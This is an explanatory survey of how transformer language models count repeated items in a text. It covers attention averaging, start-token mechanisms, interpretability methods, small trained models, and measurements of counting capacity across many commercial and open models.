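# How language models count repeated items in a text

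## The counting task and the parts of a transformer involved

Counting repeated items is one of the simplest tasks on which language models, the programs behind chat assistants, still make systematic errors. A typical prompt reads "apple, apple, apple, apple. How many apples?" Each "apple" is an item, and the comma and space between two apples form a separator. To give an immediate answer, meaning a number with no written reasoning before it, a model has to identify the apples, add exactly one to some internal quantity for each, and convert that quantity into the numeral 4, all before it writes the first character of its reply.

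Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, chose the task of counting items in a list because every item adds to the total but no item records it, so a model cannot look up the total in one place the way it can look up a date or a name. The task also needs no knowledge of the world, and nobody can dispute the correct answer. Models usually count short lists correctly and make mistakes beyond some length, and researchers want to know what happens inside the network in both cases.

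### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use the word "counting" for three tasks, and a model that does well on one may fail another. The simplest is counting identical items in a list that repeats a single word or character.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) use the term list cardinality for the number of entries in a list of different words, such as "the quick brown fox". They distinguish finding this number from counting the letters in a word, which raises separate problems.

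The third task is counting target items among distractors. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, ask how many apples are in "apple, peach, orange, pear, apple" (the answer is 2). Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, use much longer texts for the same task, scattering up to 20 short records through an unrelated passage and asking how many there are.

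Counting identical items, different words, and one kind of item among distractors places different demands on a model. Identical items can be told apart only by their position in the list. Every entry counts in a list of different words, while distractors require the model to filter before it adds. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models all three tasks in nearly the same wording, with the words separated by spaces instead of commas. Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, answered 8 for ten apples but counted ten different words correctly. Two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, got both of those lists right but failed on nine apples with one banana in fifth place, answering 10 and 8 respectively. Each answer comes from a single prompt, so these results don't give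 error rates. Hasani and colleagues measured accuracy on mixed lists of up to nine fruits with some repeats. A Llama 3 model was right 94% of the time when the question named one fruit and 6% of the time when it asked for the total. The total is always larger than the count of one fruit, which explains some of that gap but hardly all of it.

Counting accuracy also depends on model generation. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion or more parameters were close to perfect on lists of up to 20 entries.

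### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The splitting can affect counting because the tokenizer, the program that does it, might merge two items into one token. Venkatesh checked for this and found that ten space-separated words became exactly ten tokens in all five models.

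The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to take apart, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe what each layer does as an addition:

new vector = old vector + attention result + MLP result

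Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates these additions. Because layers add to this vector instead of overwriting it, information that an early layer adds at the third apple can remain until the last layer unless a later layer cancels it. Below, "state" means the residual stream of one token after one layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's state. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the available tokens and gets one score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream.

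That averaging is awkward for counting. If a head gives equal weight to four identical apples and none to anything else, each apple gets a weight of 1/4, and the average equals the value of a single apple. With eight apples, each weight is 1/8 and the average is the same, so the head's output does not depend on the number of apples. The output can reflect the count only if something else shares the weight. For example, if the first token of the text always gets the same score as an apple, its weight is 1/5 with four apples and 1/9 with eight, so its weight indicates the count.

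The other part of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. It multiplies a state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this in the same way at every position, without access to any other token. An MLP block could turn "share of 1/5" into "four", but it could not get any information from the apple tokens.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final token by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token. In a counting prompt, the final token is the answer position, the last token before the number, and the model predicts the number from the state there.

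### Why the list cannot wait for the question

Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A head that updates the third apple can use the first three apples and the separators between them, but nothing after them. A change at the last position therefore doesn't affect any earlier position, so the experiments in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) recompute only the last position.

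Because of this rule, the states at the four apples in "apple, apple, apple, apple. How many apples?" would be exactly the same if the text went on "Which fruit is this?" The question therefore cannot affect what the model stores there. The model may still store a count if it has learned during training to track repeats in general. Otherwise, it has to count later, at the tokens of the question or at the answer position.

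Putting the question first removes the constraint, and Hasani and colleagues tried both orders on lists of one to nine items. With identical items, Qwen2.5 7B scored 92% and Llama 3 scored 94% in either order. When every fruit in the list was different and the question named one of them, putting the question first raised Qwen2.5's score from 58% to 89% but lowered Llama 3's from 100% to 78%.

### Two ways to arrive at four

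Within these rules, a transformer could count in two ways. It could keep a running count and update it at each item, or it could count all the items in a single step at the answer position. Hasani and colleagues describe much the same choice, between summing all items simultaneously and reading out a count computed earlier. For the four apples, the states would hold the following.

| Position | With a running count | With a single gathering |
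|---|---|---|
| First apple | apple, 1 so far | apple |
| Second apple | apple, 2 so far | apple |
| Third apple | apple, 3 so far | apple |
| Fourth apple | apple, 4 so far | apple |
| Answer position | 4, copied from the fourth apple | 4, worked out from all four apples |

With a running count, a head at the second apple reads "1" from the first apple's state, and the layer writes "2". The third apple reads from the second, and so on. The count is complete before the question arrives, so the answer position only has to find the last item and copy its count. A head can use only what earlier layers have written, so the third apple cannot hold "3" until at least one layer after the second apple holds "2". A strict chain therefore needs a layer per item. The model could avoid this if every item gathered information from all earlier items in parallel, and the total would still end up at the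 last item.

In a single gathering, each apple's state needs to carry only the fact that it is an apple. One or more heads at the answer position spread their attention weight over all four apples, and MLP blocks convert the result into a number, perhaps through the shrinking share described above. The model selects the apples after reading the question, which suits a list that comes before the question and an unpredictable target. Shan and colleagues found heads that spread their weight this way over scattered records when a model answered immediately. The records' own states also carried a partly readable running index, so a model may combine a single gathering with a running count.

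Either of two experiments can distinguish these procedures. One replaces the state at the fourth apple with the state at the ninth apple of a longer list. If the answer position copies a running count, the model should then answer 9. If it gathers items, the model should still answer 4, because any apple's state counts as one item. The other experiment blanks out the second apple and leaves the later states unchanged. A model that gathers items should then answer 3, while one that copies the count from the last apple should still answer 4.

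### Four ways of looking inside

A linear probe is a formula of the form count ≈ w · h + b, where h is a state and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples with known counts. Venkatesh ran 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words, saved the state at the last token after every layer, and fitted a separate probe for each layer, always testing it on a prompt left out of the fit. The usual measure of success is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. A high R² on new prompts shows that the state contains the count in a form that one weighted sum can extract, but not that any later part of the model extracts it. Barez and colleagues warn that elaborate probes can fit noise, and they advise researchers to keep probes simple and check them against a control probe trained on random labels.

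The logit lens applies the model's last step, the unembedding matrix, directly to a state from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. This produces a ranking of tokens, which can show that "8" already ranks first at layer 14 of 16. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) classes both the lens and probes as largely descriptive tools. The lens misses any count that the network stores in a different form from the one it uses to output numerals. Hasani and colleagues found it too noisy for counts, and they found the same of the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer. Qwen2.5 has no single token for "10", so Venkatesh could not follow that answer through the model's layers.

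Activation patching is the experiment with the ninth apple. Researchers run the model on one text, save a state, and insert it at a chosen position and layer while the model processes another text. If the answer follows the inserted state, that state carries information that the model uses. Hasani and colleagues built a tool on this principle, CountScope, which moves the state of a single item into a short prompt with a placeholder and a counting question, and records the number the model then gives. They score many of their experiments with a measure called causal influence:

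CI = ½ [ P(new | patched) − P(new | unpatched) + P(old | unpatched) − P(old | patched) ]

Here "new" is the number the hypothesis predicts, and "old" is the number the model gave before the patch. A complete switch from old to new scores 1, and a patch with no effect scores 0. A successful patch shows that the state is enough to change the answer in that pair of texts, but not that it is the only route. A failed patch may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer or position. A whole state also contains much more than the count.

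Ablation removes a head or an MLP block by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the answer changes, the part was involved. Because removing almost any part changes something, Shan and colleagues compare the heads they suspect with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer does not show that the part was unused, because other parts may hold the same information. A changed answer is also ambiguous. When Venkatesh switched off an MLP block that had pushed Llama-3.2-1B towards the wrong answer 8, the model printed 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words.

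### A readable count need not be a used one

Belinkov (2021) observes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that early studies largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. Experiments on counting give good reason to doubt this. Dai and Fan fitted probes in six models with public weights and could read the count from the final token's state at every depth they tried. When they edited that state so that the probe would read a different count, the answer stayed the same almost everywhere. Replacing the entire final-layer state with one from another prompt changed the answer, so the state held the answer in a different form from the one the probe had found. In three of the six models, an edit like the first one changed the answer when Dai and Fan made it across the item positions in the middle layers. Shan and colleagues could not reliably raise or lower answers by shifting the state at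 the last scattered record along a probe's direction, though they tried this on only ten prompts per model.

The gap also appears outside counting. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, for a probe that separates true from false statements, the features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model that counts objects in images. Its middle-layer states influenced the answer although probes could barely read a count from them, while final-layer states at the same objects were easy to read but had no influence. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a state does not affect the answer.

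Three questions remain to be answered with the evidence on text. Does a model store the count at the items, at the separators, or nowhere before the answer position? What steps turn the count into the printed number? Why do steps that work for four apples fail for larger numbers?

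## What proofs and small trained transformers show about counting

An attention head outputs an average, which does not contain the total, so a transformer that counts has to recover the total in some other way. Proofs show which methods a network of a given design could use. To find out which methods training produces, researchers train small transformers only on counting and then examine how they work internally.

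### Averages keep proportions and lose totals

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a transformer with neither positional encoding nor a causal mask, the tokens' states depend on the ratio of ones to zeros in the text, not on how many there are. Positional encoding is information about each token's place in the text, and the causal mask is the rule that a token can use only itself and earlier tokens. Without them, a transformer cannot distinguish "10" from "1100". Suppose a head that updates the 0 in "10" puts 70% of its weight on the 0 and 30% on the 1. In "1100" each digit appears twice with the same key, so the 0s get 35% each and the 1s get 15% each, and the weighted average is the same. The 0s and 1s therefore leave the layer in the same states as in the shorter text. The MLP block processes each token separately, so it can't undo this, and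 every later layer also starts from equal states.

The causal mask distinguishes these two texts, because the first 0 in "1100" can use two 1s and the 0 in "10" only one. It doesn't help with a text that consists entirely of apples, because the head averages one apple vector at the first apple and four identical ones at the fourth, and the result is the same. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) bases one of its proofs on such texts. Rotary positional encoding, which Llama models use, doesn't help either. It rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so the attention weights vary with distance, but the head still averages identical values.

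In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained transformers to print the running count at every item in a list of 50 identical tokens. Models without positional encoding and models with rotary encoding got 2% of the numbers right, which is the score for printing the same number at all 50 positions. Models that write the position into each token's vector got 100%, but they may have used the position instead of counting, because in a list that starts at the beginning of the text, the seventh item is the token at position 7.

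Barbero and colleagues also argue that long repetitive texts become indistinguishable even with the causal mask in place. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. One extra token among a thousand hardly changes the attention weights, so the two final states get closer as the text grows, until the computer rounds them to the same numbers. The model must then give both texts the same answer, so at least one count is wrong. The argument holds only if the influence of the positional encoding fades to nothing with distance, and they note that other encodings might avoid the problem.

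Measurements in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, showed that the final-layer states for two lists of ones differing by a single one grew closer as the lists got longer. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest the number format can represent. The difference shrank more slowly when the lists contained random digits. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states apart, so results for an unbroken string of ones may not hold for a list with separators.

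This collapse doesn't explain all the errors that Barbero and colleagues report. Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, often answered 100 when asked to count about a hundred or more ones. Rounding could make a model confuse 100 with 101, but it wouldn't explain why the model favoured 100 over nearby numbers. Barbero and colleagues suspect the model was estimating the quantity and answering with a common number.

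### A start token as a reference

An attention head can encode the count if it also attends to a token that the model does not count, such as the special start token that many language models put at the beginning of every text. If the head attends only to the n items and the start token, and gives them all the same score, the start token's weight is 1/(n + 1). If the start token's value vector is 1 in some direction and the items' value vectors are 0 there, the head adds 1/(n + 1) to the residual stream in that direction, and an MLP block can convert that to n.

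Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that one layer can recover every token's position without positional encoding if the text begins with a start token. A head that attends to all earlier tokens can count them. Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) add in *Contextual Counting* that a head that attends to only one kind of token can count that kind in the same way.

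Each further item lowers the start token's weight by less than the one before:

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

| Items (n) | Weight on the start token | Drop when one more item arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0076 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.0022 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The weight still determines the count at n = 50, but the MLP block has to amplify a difference about 130 times smaller than at n = 3. Small disturbances also start to matter. If 1% of the head's attention leaked to tokens that are not items, the MLP block would compute 3.04 for three items, which still rounds to 3. For 50 items it would compute 50.5, halfway between 50 and 51.

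The number format also limits counting. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent 1/50 and 1/51, the weights for 49 and 50 items, as different numbers because they differ by 2%. But bfloat16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so if a head adds either weight to a state entry of 1, the result rounds to the same number unless the head has scaled the weights up first.

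Yehudai and colleagues use a related construction, in which the last token of the text is both the reference and the token to count. If it occurs c times and attends only to its own copies, its weight on itself is 1/c, and an MLP block with four neurons for each possible count turns 1/c into c. They also state that the block's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text, but their proof has a gap. They argue that each straight piece of the block's curve can cover only about three neighbouring counts, but a piece can cover more when the counts are larger. For example, the line 199.59 − 9919x, with x = 1/c, stays within half a unit of c for every count from 91 to 109. The necessary width therefore grows roughly with the square root of the length. Even at four neurons per count, a list of 50 would need only 200, and each MLP block of GPT-2 small has 3,072, so width is not what stops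 models from counting at such lengths.

The start-token weight is one possible mechanism. Some of the small models described below use it, but none of these papers shows that a large pretrained model does.

### Telling many kinds of token apart

To ignore everything except the items, a head must be able to distinguish them from other tokens. Yehudai and colleagues study how hard this is when the question may name any token. They prove that with a vocabulary of m different tokens and vectors of length d, one layer with one head can count any token exactly in a text of any length if d is at least m. Each kind of token gets its own axis. For example, if a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), the vectors in "a a b a c" add up to (3, 1, 1), and the MLP block picks out the entry for the token in question. Softmax attention actually gives the average, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the model also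 needs the length of the text, five tokens, to recover the counts. In an appendix, Yehudai and colleagues note that access to this length makes counting easier.

If m is larger than d, the vectors cannot all be at right angles, so tokens of one kind affect the count of another. Once m reaches 2d, the vectors of at least one pair of tokens overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). For d = 64 that is about 0.09, so 50 copies of one token can shift the count of the other by more than 4.

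A model can avoid most of this leakage by filtering with attention, as in the 1/c construction, which works for any d somewhat above the logarithm of m, but this requires larger weights. The tiny attention weights on many non-matching tokens add up, so a matching token's score has to exceed theirs by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and by more if the vectors overlap. For networks of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues prove that some text of N + 1 tokens produces an error of at least N/2 minus a term that depends on the size of the weights. A network with fixed weights must therefore miscount some texts once they are long enough.

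The allowance is large at realistic model sizes. It contains the factor 1/(m^(1/d) − 1), which is about 350 for a vocabulary of m = 100,000 and vectors of d = 4,000 numbers. This factor multiplies a term that grows exponentially with the number of layers unless the weights are small. For a list of 50 apples, the formula then gives a minimum error below zero, so it does not rule out exact counting.

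To test the theory, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers, texts of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512. The error, measured relative to the expected count, rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, and longer vectors delayed the rise. Once the vocabulary was well above the vector length, the models did no better than a baseline that always guesses the average count. Extra layers and heads reduced the error but did not change the trend.

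Yehudai and colleagues call this a sharp transition at d = m, but the rise they describe is gradual. Their theory doesn't predict a sharp break either. They prove a lower bound on the network's sensitivity to its input for the related task of counting the most frequent token. When d = 64, this bound rises by only about half as the vocabulary grows from 64 to 512 tokens. The experiment does show that it is harder to train the network to count accurately as the vocabulary grows.

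### Comparing tokens or looking them up

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) trained thousands of one-layer transformers to write, for each token in a list, how often that token occurs in the list. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The lists had ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and the models had neither positional encoding nor a causal mask. They varied the vector length and the number of hidden neurons in the MLP block from 1 to 128.

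They describe two ways to do the task. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens. Each token attends most to its own copies and to a start token, and the start token's weight indicates how many copies there are. In their hand-built version, the start token and the matching tokens score 1 and all others score 0. For a token that occurs k times among ten, softmax then gives the start token a weight of e/((k + 1)e + 10 − k), where e is Euler's number. The weight is 0.188 for one occurrence, 0.168 for two, 0.152 for three, and 0.091 for ten. The MLP block only has to read this one number, so one hidden neuron is enough.

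In inventory-based counting, attention mixes all ten tokens in the list without needing to compare them. The MLP block acts as a lookup table with one neuron for each kind of token in the vocabulary. The neuron that matches the current token measures that token's share of the mixture, and since every list has ten tokens, the share gives the count. With 32 kinds of token, this takes at least 32 hidden neurons.

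Training found these solutions at roughly the sizes the constructions predict. With a start token, models reached close to 100% accuracy with a single hidden neuron if the vectors had more than 32 numbers. With softmax attention and no start token, the vectors needed more than 32 numbers and the hidden layer needed more than 32 neurons. Softmax attention weights sum to one, so without a start token a single neuron has no reference quantity to use, and the model has to look up each kind of token separately.

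Behrens and colleagues also tested the role of the start token in a trained model with two hidden neurons and 99.9% accuracy. They gave its MLP block artificial mixtures that contained more or less of the start token, and the predicted count changed with the amount. This result is stronger than the proofs because it shows that a trained model relied on that amount.

Shortening the vectors did not make the models fail abruptly. Counts are whole numbers, so a little interference between tokens does no harm as long as the result rounds to the right one, and softmax can reduce the interference further. Behrens and colleagues calculate that vectors of about seven numbers can be enough for 32 kinds of token, and the most compact models they trained came close to that. They also built a solution by hand that uses only four numbers per vector, but training never found it, perhaps because it depends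 on extremely precise arithmetic. With the same amount of training, models did worse on lists of 30 tokens than on lists of ten.

### Counting within marked regions

A prompt usually asks for a count within some part of the text, such as one list among several paragraphs. Golkar and colleagues studied a simple version of this task, in which a model counts the ones inside each pair of square brackets in a sequence of zeros and ones. For "0 1 [ 1 0 1 ] 0 [ 0 1 ]", the correct counts are 2 and 1. They trained small models on sequences of 512 tokens with four bracketed regions. Each model had an encoder layer that reads the sequence and a decoder layer that gives one count per region, and each layer had one attention head.

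In the best model, the encoder marks each 1 with the number of its region. Every 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If both kinds of bracket get equal weight, opening brackets take all of the weight in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third and 4/7 in the fourth. Each region therefore has its own proportion, so an average is enough to tell the regions apart. The decoder head for a region then attends to the ones that carry that region's mark and to the start token. For n ones, the model's output is:

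f(n) = softmax( n · a₁ · v₁ + a₀ · v₀ )

Here a₁ is the attention weight of a single 1, a₀ is that of the start token, and v₁ and v₀ are what each contributes to the scores of the possible answers. One contribution rises with the size of the answer and the other falls, and the balance between them puts the peak near n. The start token acts as a bias term, a constant against which the model weighs the ones. Without it, all the weight would be on the ones and the output would not change with n. The peak also widens as n grows, so the model is less certain of larger counts even though it has identified every 1 correctly.

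Models without a start token used other tokens as a reference. One used the closing brackets, of which there were always four in training. It handled shorter sequences but failed when Golkar and colleagues tested it on sequences with three regions. Another type of solution used the zeros, whose number was usually close to half the sequence length. It handled three regions but failed on sequences of 300 tokens. On the original task these models were about as accurate as the one with the start token, so test accuracy alone was not enough to tell which reference a model used.

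Positional encoding affected which solution training found. The most accurate models had no positional encoding, but many runs without it never reached a good solution. Rotary encoding led to good solutions more often and was better with three regions. The best rotary models stored the relevant information where the rotation is negligible, so they had the same circuit as the best model without positional encoding. Absolute encoding, which gives each position its own vector, did much worse because learning to ignore position was difficult. Models without a causal mask barely learned the task. With only three training runs per setting, small differences between encodings could be due to chance.

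### Lists longer than any in training

Children who have learned the first few number words eventually grasp that adding one item always means moving to the next word. To see whether transformers learn the same rule, Chang and Bisk trained them on counts up to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. They compared transformers with one, two or four layers to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a single state at each step.

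When a model is tested on texts longer than those it was trained on, the way it represents positions can distort the results. Yehudai and colleagues trained models on texts of 50 tokens and tested them on up to 400, and the error rose sharply as soon as the texts exceeded the training length. But the models learned a separate vector for each position, and training never updated the vectors after position 50, which alone could have caused the errors. Chang and Bisk avoided this problem by numbering positions from a random starting point during training, so their models had also seen the later positions.

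Chang and Bisk also had to teach the models the number words above 50 without showing them lists that long. Adding the sequence "1 2 3 … 100" to the training data did not help. The models learned which number follows which, but never applied this to lists. They then added a helper token, b, which appeared up to 100 times in training, while the main token, a, appeared at most 50 times. In another variant, each list began with a number k, and the model had to count on from k + 1. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on lists of 51 to 100 a's.

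| Training material | No positional encoding | Sine waves | Learned vectors | Rotary | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists up to 50 and the number sequence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lists up to 50 and a helper token up to 100 | 100% | 76% | 81% | 100% | 93% |
| The same, with a shifted start | 100% | 100% | 81% | 79% | 18% |

These are the best results from five runs, measured at the best point in training, so they are upper limits. The models had already learned to count b up to 100 and only had to transfer that to a, so the 100% scores do not show that a model can extend its counting. When Chang and Bisk removed this help, models with one or two layers struggled. Some four-layer models succeeded, but different forms of counting needed different positional encodings. Older recurrent networks, the RNN and the LSTM, succeeded at every task.

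The difference fits how the two kinds of network work. A recurrent network applies the same update at each item, so learning to add one for the first 50 items also covers the 51st. A transformer that converts a share of attention into a number has to learn which number each share represents, and training on lists of up to 50 items does not teach it to map 1/52 to 51. No single positional encoding solves this. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models on ten other tasks, including sorting and addition, and found that those without positional encoding performed best on longer inputs. Chang and Bisk, however, conclude that transformers need positional encoding to count beyond their training range.

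### What carries over to large pretrained models

The impossibility proofs based on averaging apply to few real prompts. Large models usually have positional encoding and a causal mask, and their prompts usually contain separators, the words of the question and often a start token. Any of these might serve as a reference. It still holds that a head that gathers items with softmax attention needs such a reference, and that the signal for one more item gets weaker as the count grows. These would produce good accuracy on short lists and errors on long ones. Measurements are needed to tell whether neighbouring counts really crowd together inside large models.

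The small models also had the advantage of training on a single task, with huge numbers of examples in a fixed format. Large models learn to count as a by-product of predicting text, and their training data seems to affect how well they do it. Yehudai and colleagues asked four pretrained models for an immediate answer on lists of 5 to 30 numbers. The errors of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B grew quickly with length, while those of Qwen2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini also grew but were much smaller. The researchers attribute the better results to training on code, mathematics and synthetic data. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and there were only ten lists per setting. Each list contained at most eight different numbers, far fewer than the length of the models' vectors, so the test provides little evidence about the proposed limit at d = m.

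Golkar and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, correctly counted 19% of regions at 128 tokens and 2% at 512 when it answered immediately. Behrens and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rarely gave the right count for items that occurred more than five times in a list of ten. These models have far more capacity than the small networks that solve such tasks, so limited capacity alone can't explain the failures. The experiments don't show what went wrong inside the models.

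Most of the constructions and trained circuits in these papers also have only one or two layers and gather the items in a single step. A model with dozens of layers could instead build up a running count as it reads the list, and that count would not have to take the form of a shrinking attention weight. Researchers could test for the start-token mechanism by stopping the heads that gather items from attending to the start token and checking whether the answers change. Unchanged answers would not settle the matter, because the models that Golkar and colleagues trained without a start token used brackets or zeros instead. The experiment would also have to block attention to separators and the words of the question.

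## How far current models can count before they fail

Dai and Fan made the largest set of measurements on general-purpose models, testing 205 models from Llama-3.2-1B to leading commercial models of 2026. For each model they estimated a counting capacity, the list length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items.

### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan ask a model how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", with a standing instruction to reply with only one whole number. They switch off tools so the model cannot run a program to count the items. They start with one item, add one at a time, and ask once at each length. They accept only the exact number as correct. Where the provider allows it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero.

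Each scan gives a row of right and wrong answers, and the length at which the model first answers wrongly is a poor summary of that row. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length, so its first error was usually an isolated mistake. The first error also depends on how many lengths the researchers test, because each extra question is another chance for a mistake. When Dai and Fan kept only every fifth question, the first error came 12 items later on average, while the capacity calculated by their own method typically changed by 2.

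Their method fits two accuracy rates to the whole row, p₁ up to some length and p₂ beyond it, with p₁ above one half and p₂ below. For a cut after the first k of n questions, the fit has the log-likelihood

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of correct answers before and after the cut, p₁ is c₁/k and p₂ is c₂/(n − k). The counting capacity is the cut with the highest value. Suppose a model gets 58 of the first 60 lengths right and 3 of the next 40. A cut at 60 has a value of −19.4, while a single rate of 61% for all 100 lengths has a value of −66.9. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if its value exceeds the single rate's by more than ln n, which is 4.6 here, so this cut passes easily. The typical margin in their data was about 40.

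One of the two rates has to be above one half and the other below it. Otherwise, the fit could give a very reliable model a misleading capacity by placing the cut between a stretch without errors and a stretch with 5% errors, where the model is still counting well. Guessing does little to inflate the result. A model that knew only the rough size of the list and picked one of the four likeliest numbers would have less than one chance in a thousand of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

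Repeated scans of the same model give similar but not identical capacities. Dai and Fan rescanned the region around the breaking point five times in nine models, and the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the capacity. Scans that started from short lists varied more, and one scan can differ from others of the same model by 20 to 30%, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that their capacities differ.

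### Capacities from 2 to 627

In 256 measurements, the model stopped counting reliably because it gave wrong answers, always far below the limit of 3,000 items that Dai and Fan had set. Most of the other measurements give only a lower bound, because the model used up its 8,192 output tokens. The highest capacity was 627, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with written reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same model reached 580, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 12 and Llama-3.2-1B reached 2. There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested 91 models in both settings. Reasoning did not change the median capacity, and the medians below combine both settings.

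| Release year | Models | Median capacity | Median context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 35 | 12,288 |
| 2024 | 22 | 27 | 128,000 |
| 2025 | 82 | 44 | 230,400 |
| 2026 | 77 | 56 | 1,000,000 |

The context window, the longest text a model accepts, grew about 80-fold from 2023 to 2026, while median counting capacity rose 1.6-fold. The 2023 figures come from only four models, though, and their median capacity was higher than that of the 22 models from 2024. From 2024 to 2026, capacity doubled and context windows grew about eightfold, so counting still lagged behind, but by much less.

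Newer models from the same company do not always count further. Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 all had capacities of about 600, but capacity fell to 158 in Opus 4.7 and 133 in Opus 4.8 with reasoning off. Opus 5 reached 179. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a capacity of 320 and Sonnet 5 only 92. Google's models improved, from 119 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 518 for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 208, twice the capacity of GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 dropped back to 105. Dai and Fan do not explain the fall in the Opus line. They take Anthropic's unchanged price across the Opus releases they compared as a sign that it had not substituted a smaller model, but price is weak evidence of size.

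Larger models tend to have higher capacity, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between size and capacity among the 103 models with a published number of parameters. Capacity also correlates with the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task a model can complete. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. They found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it holds after correcting for that search. But 24 models are too few to establish that capacity improves predictions of the time horizon, let alone that counting helps with long tasks.

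### How sharply accuracy falls

Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, gave the exact count at every length up to 317, apart from a few slips. When Dai and Fan pooled five repeat scans and smoothed the result, its accuracy fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345. Claude Sonnet 5, which had a capacity of 89 with reasoning on and 92 with it off, fell from 80% to 20% between 86 and 104 items, and GPT-5 did so between 98 and 107. In most models this drop spanned about a tenth of the capacity. The widest was GPT-5.6 Sol's, from 93 to 134 items.

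An estimate that gradually became less precise as the list grew would not produce so steep a fall. Suppose a model's internal estimate had a normally distributed error whose standard deviation grew in proportion to the length of the list, and the model rounded the estimate to a whole number. It would be right 80% of the time when the standard deviation was 0.39 items, and 20% of the time when it was 1.97. The list would have to grow fivefold for accuracy to fall that far, but Fable 5's accuracy fell that far when the list grew by only 10%.

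### What the wrong answers look like

When a list exceeds the model's capacity, many wrong answers are off by a constant amount, usually one to five items. In lists of more than about a hundred items, there are also clusters of answers that are 50 too low and 100 too low or too high. Other answers are the same round number whatever the length of the list. The offsets suggest that the model still has part of the count, while the round numbers look like guesses.

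Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash shows the hundred-item error most clearly. In one scan it gave 56 answers for counts beyond its capacity. Of these, 47 were wrong, and 32 of the wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56, so the errors were mostly in the hundreds.

Gemini 3.7 Flash could be exactly 100 short because it makes a mistake when writing a three-digit number, such as getting the first digit wrong. To test this, Dai and Fan repeated the scan with other answer formats. The model was exactly 100 short in 31 of 62 errors when it wrote the count in English words, and in 42 of 58 when it wrote four digits separated by spaces. When asked for only the last digit, it was right for 233 of 240 lists of up to 479 items. The way the model writes its final answer is therefore not the cause. But the model reasons before it answers, using a median of 1,800 tokens,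 and it could have dropped the hundred during that reasoning.

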